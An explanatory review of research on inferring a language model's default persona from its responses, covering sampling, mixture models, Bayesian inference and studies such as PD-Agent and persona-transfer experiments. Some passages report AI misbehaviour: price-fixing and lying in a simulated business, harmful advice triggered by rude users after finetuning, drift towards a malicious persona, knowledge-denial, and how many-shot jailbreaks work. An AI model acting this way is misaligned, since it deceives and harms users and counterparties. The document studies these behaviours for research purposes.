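# Inferring a language model's persona from its responses

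## What it means to infer a persona instead of assigning one

Persona inference means estimating what a language model is characteristically like from a large number of its responses. Language models, the programs that generate text for products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recognisable habits even when nobody has given them a role to play. For example, one hedges more than another, and one tends to choose puzzles when offered a choice of tasks. A persona here is a recurring pattern of traits, values and preferences in a model's responses, and the term does not imply experience or a self.

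*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona more exactly, as the latent (unobserved) characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the way their behaviour responds to the situation stays constant. Persona and situation together should then predict what the speaker does. A description of a persona can therefore be tested on new responses, and it is a poor description if it fits only the responses already collected.

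### Where a response comes from

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. This is sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

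P(response | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

A model has a distribution of responses to a question, and each reply is a single draw from it. Suppose a model, asked whether to take a gamble, advises against it with probability 0.7. A single reply would differ from the model's usual advice three times in ten. A hundred replies would give an estimate of the probability with a standard error of about 0.046, but only for that question in that wording.

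A setting called temperature changes the distribution. The software divides every score by a number τ before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. If the answer to the gambling question depends on a choice between two tokens, a 70–30 split becomes roughly 84–16 at τ = 0.5 and nearly 100–0 at τ = 0.1, so the same model looks mildly cautious at one setting and rigidly cautious at another. Researchers cannot always choose the setting. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

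The context also affects a model's responses, and users do not see all of it. Most products insert a hidden system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes instructions to keep a warm and empathetic tone in casual or emotional conversations. A person who finds Claude warm in such a product is seeing the combined effect of the model and the prompt.

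### Training and the default persona

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. In post-training, developers train it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. After that, the model answers as a helpful assistant unless something in the prompt leads it to do otherwise. This default persona is often called the Assistant.

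Developers can't simply look up what a model's default persona is like, even though they know what they aimed for. In a post about the Assistant's character, Anthropic admits that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who it is, because associations in the training data shape its personality beyond the developers' direct control. The default persona can also shift with the topic. In simulated conversations with three openly available models, coding conversations kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like and philosophical ones moved them away from it. The researchers measured this along a direction in the models' internal activity that they named the Assistant Axis.

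### Telling a model to be cautious, and finding that it is

To assign a model the trait of caution, a researcher might write "You are a cautious adviser" at the top of the prompt, ask whether to put one's savings into a friend's restaurant, and check that the model recommends waiting and investing less. If it does, the instruction has worked. But the result is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies, because a model that is normally reckless and one that is normally timid could both pass.

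To infer that a model is cautious, a researcher sends it several hundred requests without mentioning caution, on unrelated subjects such as an investment, a persistent cough, a command that deletes old files and a winter route over a mountain pass. They record whether each response warns the user, suggests a backup or recommends the safer course. Caution in the medical answers alone might come from a narrow rule about medicine. But if careful responses recur across subjects, and more often than other models produce them on the same requests, "cautious" becomes a reasonable summary, which the researcher can then test on new requests.

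Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pragmatic Persona*, divide the research on model personas in much the same way. Much of it concerns assignment. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, describes a benchmark for how far prompting alone can make a model adopt a persona. The benchmark uses one collection of short statements both to steer the model and to profile it afterwards. Each statement expresses one side of a trait; for agreeableness, one favours treating people with kindness and another expresses a liking for arguments. Measuring how far a model can be steered is separate from measuring its default persona, but the two are connected. Yang and colleagues note that some persona dimensions resist prompting, and a trait that persists despite contrary instructions is a good candidate for part of the default.

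One experiment can include both kinds of measurement. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-27B on the same 500 tasks under fifteen persona prompts and once with no persona prompt, then fitted a separate set of preferences to each of the sixteen conditions. The condition with no persona prompt is the default Assistant. Its preferences have to be estimated like the rest, but there is no written description to check them against.

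### Three things called a latent persona

The phrase "latent persona" causes some confusion, because researchers use it, or phrases close to it, for quite different objects.

Some researchers infer personas from the responses of a group of people. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, took answers from 18,339 participants in American opinion polls and gave each participant a position in a 16-dimensional space, chosen so that positions predict answers. People with similar opinions end up near one another. The researchers grouped the participants into six clusters, then trained a small additional model to steer a language model towards the views of a chosen person or cluster. This method does infer personas, and its statistics carry over to other problems, but the personas belong to the human respondents. Yang and colleagues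 cite the work as extracting latent personas from response distributions, which is accurate only if "response" means the poll participants' answers.

Researchers can use a planted persona to score a method of inference because they know the correct answer. Yang and colleagues gave a model a hidden prompt that specified a social role, a personality, a background and interests. A second model, which had not seen the prompt, interviewed the first for three to five turns and tried to infer what the prompt contained. However, a persona written out in a paragraph may be easier to recover than one that nobody wrote down. Success with planted personas is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that a method works on a model's default persona.

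The default persona is the set of tendencies a post-trained model shows when neither a survey population nor a hidden prompt defines its persona. The discussion below is mainly about this default persona, and it covers human clusters and planted personas where they supply methods or tests.

### Why there might be a default persona to find

It is not obvious that a program trained to predict text should have a stable character. One account of why it might is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026. Predicting a novel or a forum thread well requires some model of who is speaking, so pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a large cast of characters. Post-training then acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that response and lowers the weight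 of those who would not:

P(persona | training examples) ∝ P(training examples | persona) × P(persona)

The last term represents what remains from pretraining. The result is still a spread of possible Assistants (a mixture, in statistical terms), and the conversation narrows it further.

This account makes sense of some odd results. When developers finetune a model (train it further) on insecure code, it drifts towards a malicious persona in unrelated conversations, presumably because a malicious character is more likely to write such code. The account also fits experiments by Minder and colleagues, who inserted short first-person reflections on a fixed set of values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the reflections from the start later ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while models that received them only at the end of pretraining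 still ranked learning and creativity highest, as the untreated models did. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the persona in the reflections. These models were small, with up to 3 billion parameters, but the pattern is what we would expect if post-training attaches the Assistant to a character that already exists.

I read *Story Imprinting* (2026) as evidence against the idea that training only selects a persona already learned in pretraining, but not as evidence against a default persona. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, including 100 in which a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The finetuned model did the same in 16% of conversations where a simulated user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Stories about other people are not direct evidence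 about who the Assistant is. In related experiments, the behaviour that carried over was an arbitrary quirk, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and it is hard to believe that the model had already learned a character like that in pretraining. The researchers suggest instead that the model matches patterns between similar internal states. The character's resemblance to the Assistant still mattered a lot, since the Assistant took up a helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and a dismissive character's in about 10%.

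The finding is evidence against the idea that training only selects a persona, but much weaker evidence against the existence of a default one. It also shows that inferring a persona from a narrow range of conversations can mislead, since anyone who had sampled only polite ones would have described this model as harmless.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for all of a model's agency, by which they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. On one extreme view, the underlying model has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. On the opposite view, the model is a neutral simulator and all the agency belongs to the character. An intermediate view allows for a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Their example is a model trained to be knowledgeable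 but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 when asked about the Games. The denials might read the same in both cases, but only the first character is dishonest.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model stayed near even odds across many variants. The Assistant's preferences thus affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the underlying model has taken on those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model generates.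 Anthropic's researchers do not think such observations settle the question.

### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is self-report, meaning a model's answers to questions about itself, whether in a personality questionnaire or a casual conversation. *Story Imprinting* mentions that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university. Self-reports are easy to collect and repeat, but training can change a model's self-descriptions without changing its behavior. When the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on stories that differed only in the helpful character's university, the Assistant showed the quirk of the elite-university characters in 49.6% of conversations and that of the others in 21.7%. This result tentatively supports the "MIT" answer, although resembling people from elite universities is a weaker claim than the self-report makes.

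An observer's rating replaces the model's self-report. A person, or more often another language model, reads the transcripts and scores them for a trait. The scores reflect the rater's own errors, including any tendency to mistake a polite tone for kindness.

Behavioural data are records of what a model does and writes while it performs tasks. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. A questionnaire about honesty might well have missed this behaviour. Behavioural data also include choices between options, which let researchers compare a model's stated preferences (what it says it values) with its revealed preferences (what its choices imply). Minder and colleagues inferred such choices from the probabilities the model gave to each option, because a model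 that writes out its answer may decline to choose.

Researchers mostly describe the personas they infer in terms borrowed from psychology. The Big Five are broad dimensions of human personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values are ten broad goals that people rank differently as guides to life: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Psychologists developed both schemes by studying people, so a model's score on "extraversion" means something only if the behaviours that go together in people also go together in the model.

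## The persona as a hidden variable behind a model's responses

A persona is a latent variable: researchers see only the responses and have to work out the persona from them. The simplest statistical treatment assumes that a model can answer as any of several personas, and that the context determines how much weight each one gets. The probability of a response is then a weighted average over the personas:

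P(response | context) = Σₖ P(persona k | context) × P(response | persona k, context)

If a language model's responses depend on a hidden persona, they follow what statisticians call a mixture model. For example, a language model might have only two personas, one cautious and one bold. When asked whether it would back up some files before deleting them, the cautious persona answers yes with probability 0.8 and the bold one with probability 0.4. If the personas have equal weight, the model answers yes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

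*PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) uses this formula to work out how to make a model act as a chosen persona, which means raising that persona's weight until it dominates the average. Choi and Li tested Llama-2, a small chat model from 2023, on 99 personas. Each persona came with 1,000 statements, half of which someone with that persona would endorse, and they asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say.

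With no further prompting, Llama-2's answers matched the target persona 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the model to assume the persona by name alone lowered the figure to 53.9%. Adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%, and three well-chosen example statements with answers raised it to 88.1%. So a prompt can greatly change how much weight the model gives a persona, but naming the persona does not reliably increase that weight.

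To choose the examples, Choi and Li scored each statement by how much more probable it is from the persona than from the model in general:

score = log P(statement | persona) − log P(statement)

They estimated the first term with a copy of the model finetuned on the persona's statements. For an interest in literature, the copy gave high probability to lines like "Reading is an important part of my life", which many people would say. The score favoured more specific statements, such as one about speculating on the biographical factors in writers' work. Examples chosen by the copy's probability alone reached only 72.1%. A statement is good evidence for a persona when other personas would be unlikely to make it, and this matters just as much when inferring a persona.

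Choi and Li measured how far their examples moved the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.07 for agreeableness and 3.44 for narcissism. This difference is consistent with post-training having given agreeable personas most of the starting weight.

*R²A* (2026) restates the formula with the persona prompt as an explicit part of the context and names its two factors. "Persona selection" is the probability of each persona given the task and the prompt, and "persona realization" is the probability of a behaviour given the persona and the task. The split describes what the model does overall and does not require the model to have a separate component for each factor.

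Responses alone may not show whether a prompt changed the personas' weights or how each persona responds. Suppose a prompt asking for care raises the probability of a yes in the file example from 0.6 to 0.7. The cautious persona's weight may have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Or the weights may have stayed equal while both personas became more careful, with their probabilities of a yes rising to 0.9 and 0.5.

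### Working backwards from responses

Inference runs in the opposite direction, from responses to personas, by Bayes' rule:

P(persona k | responses) ∝ P(persona k) × P(response 1 | persona k) × P(response 2 | persona k) × …

Suppose the cautious and bold personas start at equal odds, and the same persona gives three independent yes answers to questions like the one about the files. A yes is twice as probable from the cautious persona, so each one doubles the odds that the speaker is cautious, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1. The probability that the speaker is the cautious persona is then 8/9, or about 0.89.

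If the model answered no to a fourth question, the odds would fall to 8:3 and the probability of the cautious persona to 0.73, because the bold persona is three times as likely to say no. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the cautious persona had started with a probability of only 0.1, the same three yes answers would have raised it to 0.47.

We can also use this result to predict the answer to a new question. After the three yes answers, the probability of a fourth is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4, or about 0.76, up from 0.6 at the start. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) applies this calculation to people. A language model supplies answer probabilities for a fixed set of persona descriptions, and each answer from a new user shifts the weights among them. The method is closely related to latent class analysis, a statistical technique that sorts respondents into unobserved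 groups.

With a model's default persona, nobody supplies the list of personas or their answer probabilities, so researchers have to estimate those too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this for a related problem, where the latent variable is the model's belief about a particular case. The researchers first estimate the general parameters from a training set, averaging over the unknown belief in each case. For a new case, they infer the belief from the model's responses to all but one of the instructions, then predict its response to the remaining one. The same test would work for a persona, but a good prediction would show only that the responses have something in common, which could be a persona or a narrower habit.

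Bayes' rule also describes, at least roughly, how a model's behaviour changes with its own context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions with the answers that a given persona would give, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would match the persona. Their account adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale:

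log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log evidence ratio from the examples

As examples accumulated, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts this S-shaped curve, but the model gave the examples less weight than exact Bayesian updating would. The evidence grew with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a fitted constant. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count only ten times as much as one.

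Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model's activations towards each persona, which shifted the curve as a change in the prior odds would. Their predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the same process inside a model. The researchers gave the model a growing list of first-person statements from one of three personas and expressed its internal state as a blend of directions, one for each persona. By the end of the list, the correct persona's share averaged 0.96. However, nobody knows the prior that a pretrained model assigns to personas, so the researchers could not compare these shares with a correct Bayesian answer.

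Two separate inferences therefore draw on the same answers. A researcher uses them to infer the model's persona, and the model, with those answers in its context, shifts towards a persona that would have given them.

### What the responses cannot settle

Imagine two models that each answer two yes-or-no questions. Model A has a single persona that answers both at random, as if tossing a coin each time. Model B is an even mixture of a persona that always says yes and a persona that always says no. Both models answer yes to each question 50% of the time, and they differ only in how the answers go together within one conversation:

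| Answers in one conversation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 25% | 0% |
| No, yes | 25% | 0% |
| No, no | 25% | 50% |

Asking each question in a separate conversation is the obvious way to get independent answers, but it removes the difference between the models. Model B may answer as the always-yes persona in one conversation and as the always-no persona in the next, so pairing its answers gives 25% in every row, just like Model A. Collecting more single-question conversations would make the 50% estimate more precise but wouldn't help tell the models apart.

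Asking more questions per conversation helps. A mixture of two personas answering two questions has five unknowns (one weight and four answer probabilities). The table has only three independent numbers, since its four percentages must add up to 100, so many different mixtures would fit it exactly. Three questions give seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is usually enough to recover both personas. Continuous traits have a separate ambiguity, called factor rotation.

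But the calculation assumes that, once the persona is fixed, one answer does not affect the next. Language models break this assumption because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. A model with a single persona that chooses its first answer with 50/50 odds and then sticks to it would produce exactly Model B's column in the table.

Neither of these descriptions has to be the true one, because an ordinary language model has nowhere to keep a persona picked at the start of a conversation. Its computations depend on the text so far, so two conversations with the same opening can diverge only through the tokens that the software happens to sample. The always-yes persona becomes the likely speaker only after the model has output "yes".

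"Mixture of personas" and "consistency with earlier answers" therefore partly describe the same process. A yes will make another yes more likely even if the model is merely repeating itself, but answers that indicate a persona should also change what the model says about unrelated subjects.

### Passing on a persona through nonsense questions

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) describes an experiment that tests this directly. The researchers gave a model either a persona prompt that told it to be aligned or one that made it misaligned in a single area of safety, such as medical, financial or sports advice. After the model had answered some safety questions in that role, they asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded the odds of yes against no. The odds differed enough to help identify which prompt the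 model had received.

They then selected the nonsense questions that best separated the two personas. For each question, they chose the answer that was relatively more likely under one persona than under the other, and they put all the questions with their answers in a new context. They then measured how much probability the model gave to aligned answers to safety questions, compared with misaligned ones they had generated earlier. As a control, they used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

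In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the misaligned persona made misaligned advice more likely in every area tested, including areas that the original prompt had not mentioned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably influenced every area, and financial advice hardly changed. Since the questions were identical in each comparison, the difference must have come from the pattern of yes and no answers, and a habit of repeating "yes" would not explain it.

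*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the result to a drive for self-consistency, meaning that a model acts on whatever persona fits the behaviour already in its context. But when the researchers removed the persona prompt before collecting the nonsense answers and left the dangerous advice in place, the effect in Mistral reversed, and the nonsense answers made its later advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model may take on a "defensive" persona when its context contains unexplained dangerous advice. This is plausible, but it is a guess made after seeing the result.

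The size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown, because the researchers chose the questions that carried the most information about the persona and measured the probabilities of prepared answers instead of reading new advice. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's answers can influence its persona later in the same conversation, even when the questions are not about the persona. So when a model answers a long questionnaire, its early answers are part of the reason its later ones agree with them. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this problem but also hides the difference between Model A and Model B.

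### A context without a persona prompt

Even without a persona prompt, the context in the mixture formula includes the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, any system prompt, and the wording and subject of the question. Each of these can change the weights. The default persona is what the model shows under some set of ordinary contexts, and a researcher has to choose that set.

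Details that should be irrelevant can change a model's responses. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, asked models to choose a pronoun for a person, with and without a short preceding text that said nothing about that person's gender. Adding the text caused large, systematic shifts in the models' choices. They had followed cultural stereotypes without context, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when the text was added. The choices began to depend instead on the gender of a pronoun referring to someone else. Testing only the question without context would therefore have revealed a stereotyping pattern that mostly disappears when the question follows other text.

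*The Persona Selection Model* allows for this dependence and explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts. It uses the same idea to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything, so the model complies too.

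A practical approach is to sample many ordinary contexts and report how the results vary between them. Averages over coding requests and over requests for personal advice can both be accurate yet describe noticeably different personas. The utilities fitted to a model's choices can also shift from one deployment to another.

### One persona or a population

If a model's weights are spread over several personas, it may be a mistake to look for a single one. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) argued early on that a model is better seen as a collection of perspectives with different values, and that different contexts bring out different ones.

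Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use a similar idea to measure models' values. They propose treating each model as a population and describing its values with a distribution instead of a single average. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios that varied economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. They scored the responses on Schwartz's ten values and placed them in the same space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values.

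The populations they found were mostly narrow. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country in the survey. The large commercial models mostly resembled a single type of respondent, high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which made up 10.5% of the human sample. Smaller open models differed from one another and resembled several types, but the answers from a single small model often varied little. On the researchers' scale, the spread within a model ranged from 0.064 for the small open model GLM-4-9B to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6.

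Even a wide spread would not show that a model contains many personas, because the scenarios differed. A single persona can respond differently to hardship and to social pressure, just as the same person can become more careful when money is short. To support the population view, researchers would need to find differences that persist when the situation is the same.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, offer a more direct test. If a population contains distinct individuals, two answers from the same individual should be more alike than two answers from different individuals. They asked ten models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, taking two answers from each of 150 simulated people. They created some of these people with prompts that gave an age, occupation and home town, and others with prompts that began with an unrelated or scrambled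 sentence from Wikipedia. They also tried higher sampling temperatures.

For human participants, the gap between variation within a person and variation between people averaged 15.82 on the researchers' measure, and no model scored close to that. Models aligned through human or AI feedback generally scored lower than similar models without that training. The scrambled and unrelated sentences increased diversity more than the persona descriptions did, so a context can affect a model's responses without describing anyone.

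In a second task, the models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Their answers disagreed with one another at least as often as people's did. But when the researchers looked for groups of simulated people who shared a way of seeing a concept, they rarely found more than one group, and most of the variation looked like noise around one shared view. People's views of politicians fell into several groups more often than their views of animals, and the models did not reproduce that difference.

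These results favour the single-persona view, but less strongly than they first appear to. Each model had only 7 billion parameters, and answers about colours and animals are weak evidence about values. In the conditions where only the temperature changed, all the simulated people received the same prompt, and Murthy and colleagues treated separate samples as separate people. A model with a mixture of personas would have drawn one afresh for each sample, so these conditions could not have detected the mixture, just as separate conversations cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. The conditions with different prompts are more informative, but they test whether prompts create distinct individuals, not whether the default already contains them.

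A single persona with some random variation seems an adequate first approximation of how a model usually answers in a given kind of context, but it may be a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model makes a reckless choice in 1% of decisions, and each conversation contains ten decisions. If a single persona makes these reckless choices at random, about 10% of conversations will contain at least one, and fewer than one in 200 will contain more than one. If instead a persona that always chooses recklessly makes all the decisions in 1% of conversations, those conversations will each contain ten reckless choices and the other 99% will contain none. A test with one decision per conversation would measure a rate of 1% in both cases.

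## Recovering personas that are already known

The simplest way to test an inference method is to use it on cases where researchers already know the answer. The answer might be a survey reply they withheld from the method or a persona they gave the model.

### Placing people by their opinions

Li and colleagues used collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems, to build their data-driven personas. A film service can use this technique to predict a customer's rating of an eleventh film from the ratings of other customers who rated the first ten similarly, without any information about the films. Li and colleagues applied it to 1,476 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls.

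They first turned each answer into a number between 0 and 1, so that "Worry a lot" became 0, "Worry a little" 0.5 and "Not worry at all" 1. They then gave every participant i a vector uᵢ and every question j a vector qⱼ, and adjusted all the vectors together until their inner products came as close as possible to the recorded answers rᵢⱼ:

minimise Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)²

The sum covers only the questions that a participant answered. With two dimensions instead of the paper's sixteen, a participant at (0.9, 0.2) and a question at (0.5, 0.3) give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the predicted answer is "Worry a little". The procedure does not use anyone's age, race or party.

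Li and colleagues grouped the participants using K-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the participants, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. They chose six clusters because adding more brought diminishing improvements. In one mostly Republican cluster, 88% of members said the Democratic Party represented people like them "not at all well", compared with 18% of all participants.

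A second, much smaller network steers a language model towards one of these personas. It converts a participant's vector into an artificial token at each layer of the language model, which then processes the question as if that token came before it. Training changes only the small network. With this steering, the open model GPT-J-6B correctly predicted 61.8% of the individual answers that the researchers had held out. Without it, the model correctly predicted 26.5% from the question alone, 31.9% when the prompt listed the person's demographic traits, and 39.3% when the prompt gave five of the person's answers to related questions.

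For participants left out of training, accuracy was 41.4% after one known answer, 52.2% after ten and 58.8% after a hundred, so most of what the method could learn about a person came from the first few answers. Replacing each person's vector with the centre of their cluster gave a lower accuracy of 55.8%, barely better than the 55.6% from using the average vector of their political party.

These are still the poll participants' personas, although Yang and colleagues cite the work as if it were about the models' personas. Collaborative filtering could in principle find models' personas too, but the table of answers would need a row for each model instead of each person, and it would need a great many models.

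### Interviewing a model with a hidden role

Yang and colleagues' own method, PD-Agent (Persona-Discovering Agent), does start from a model's responses. It interviews a target model for three to five turns. A hidden prompt gives the target its persona, for example a teacher who is high in openness, has a master's degree, lives alone in a city and likes travelling. The interviewer keeps to open-ended topics and looks for clues without asking the target directly who it is.

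Next, the interviewer searches the transcript for bridging inferences, the links that a reader supplies between things a text never explicitly connects. After "We drove to the coast. The engine overheated twice", everyone understands that the engine belongs to the car, although neither sentence mentions a car. Yang and colleagues use seven types of link, taken from the linguist Matthias Irmer:

| Link | What it connects | Example |
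|---|---|---|
| Part-of | A component and the whole | Engine, car |
| Member-of | An individual and a group | Student, class |
| Instrument | A tool and an action | Knife, murder |
| Theme | An event and what it concerns or affects | Topic, discussion |
| Cause-of | A cause and its result | Effort, success |
| In | A thing and its place or situation | Book, library |
| Temporal | Things that happen together or in sequence | Morning, breakfast |

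The concepts become the nodes of a graph and the links become its edges. PD-Agent then scores each concept by its degree centrality, which is the number of links it has divided by the number that the best-connected concept has:

importance(v) = degree(v) / largest degree in the graph

Suppose the target answers a question about its day like this: "The lesson went badly. The projector wouldn't start, and half the textbooks were at home. We had barely finished the chapter when the bell rang." The interviewer might extract four links:

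- projector → lesson (instrument)
- textbooks → lesson (instrument)
- chapter → textbooks (part-of)
- bell → lesson (temporal)

"Lesson" has three links and a score of 1, "textbooks" has two links and a score of 0.67, and "projector", "chapter" and "bell" each have one link and a score of 0.33. The interviewer predicts the persona's social role, personality, background and interests from these scores and the mix of link types.

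"Teacher" is a sensible guess, but a reader could have made it from the words alone. The graph would look the same if the speaker were a pupil, and it omits the remark that the lesson went badly, which might have been a clue to the speaker's temperament. It also gives no evidence of whether the speaker is married. The pattern of the four links could add little to the text unless they came from a much longer conversation.

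Yang and colleagues tested six models as interviewers and six as targets. Those whose sizes are public have between 1.7 billion and 80 billion parameters. The researchers scored each prediction by its cosine similarity to the true persona, and compared PD-Agent with two simpler methods. Predicting the persona directly from the transcript gave averages between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the interviewer. Adding word frequencies gave 0.80 to 0.88, and PD-Agent gave 0.90 to 0.98. Most errors were about the persona's background. In one case, the target said it had moved many times, and the interviewer concluded that it lived abroad. The detail in the target's prompt was that it lived alone.

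The improvement appears with every interviewer, but it is less clear that the links cause it. Finding bridging links is hard. When *GUMBridge* (2025) tested language models on human-annotated English documents, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.20 at recognising the phrases that depend on such a link, where 1 means finding all of them and nothing else. GPT-5 did considerably better, and *LLMBridge* (2026) has since reported the best results so far on three English datasets, though its system still has trouble with abstract and long-distance links.

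Yang and colleagues used the similar Llama-3.1-70B as one of their interviewers, and PD-Agent still averaged 0.90 with it. They do not report checking the extracted links against human judgements. The annotated documents may be a harder test than a short interview, or listing almost any set of key concepts before answering might help a model about as much as the extracted links do. Scrambling the links and seeing whether the score falls would test the second explanation.

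### What a similarity of 0.9 means

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To compare two texts, an embedding model turns each into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. Unrelated texts usually score above 0. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports scores of about 0.4 to 0.7 for unrelated sentences with embedding models in the BERT family. The scores are this high because these models' vectors all lie in a narrow cone.

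The meaning of a score also varies between embedding models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosine scores from six models with human ratings of sentence similarity. Pairs that one model scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1, while pairs that another model scored near 0.8 averaged only 0.189. People rated about a quarter of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, but one model gave 84.5% of them a cosine that high.

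Yang and colleagues do not name their embedding model or report what a wrong persona would score. That score could be high, because their personas all describe the same four things. For example, the descriptions of a married accountant and a single teacher have much in common if both people have a master's degree and live in a city.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the interviewer, direct prediction averaged 0.77 and PD-Agent 0.91. Without knowing how a randomly chosen wrong persona would score, we cannot tell whether direct prediction was nearly good enough or close to useless. If a wrong persona scored 0.3, direct prediction would have covered 67% of the distance from there to a perfect match, and PD-Agent 87%. If it scored 0.7, those figures would be 23% and 70%. Comparing each prediction with the personas planted in the other interviews would answer the question with almost no extra work, as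 would reporting how often the interviewer got each attribute right.

PD-Agent's lead over the simpler methods is more reliable, since all three presumably used the same embedding model. Tacheny found that the six embedding models ranked pairs of sentences about equally well, even though their scores meant different things. But part of the lead could come from wording. The extraction prompt asks for standard concepts of one to three words, and a prediction built from those may resemble the short entries in the persona description more closely than one written from the full transcript.

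The experiments also included no interviews with a target that lacked a planted persona. PD-Agent would presumably still have filled in a job, an education and a family status, because those are the categories it predicts. For a default persona, most of these categories have no true answer. The abstract of *Discovering the Latent Persona of Large Language Models via Bridging Inference*, an earlier presentation of the work, describes the result as identifying the target's "assigned persona characteristics", which is more accurate than the later paper's references to "inherent" personas.

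### Planting a persona and keeping a control

A planted-persona test can include the missing controls. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model under a hidden prompt giving it one of 36 personas, including a narcissist, a Buddhist and someone interested in mathematics. Both versions said whether they would make various statements and explained why. For each persona, the statements came from the other 35 personas' sets, so the test of the Buddhist, for example, used statements about guns, art or wealth.

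For each set of statements, a language model read 20 pairs of responses and wrote a short description of how the two versions differed. A second model then received that description and a response the first model had not seen, and rated which version had probably written it. The researchers kept a description only if these ratings reliably separated the two versions after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

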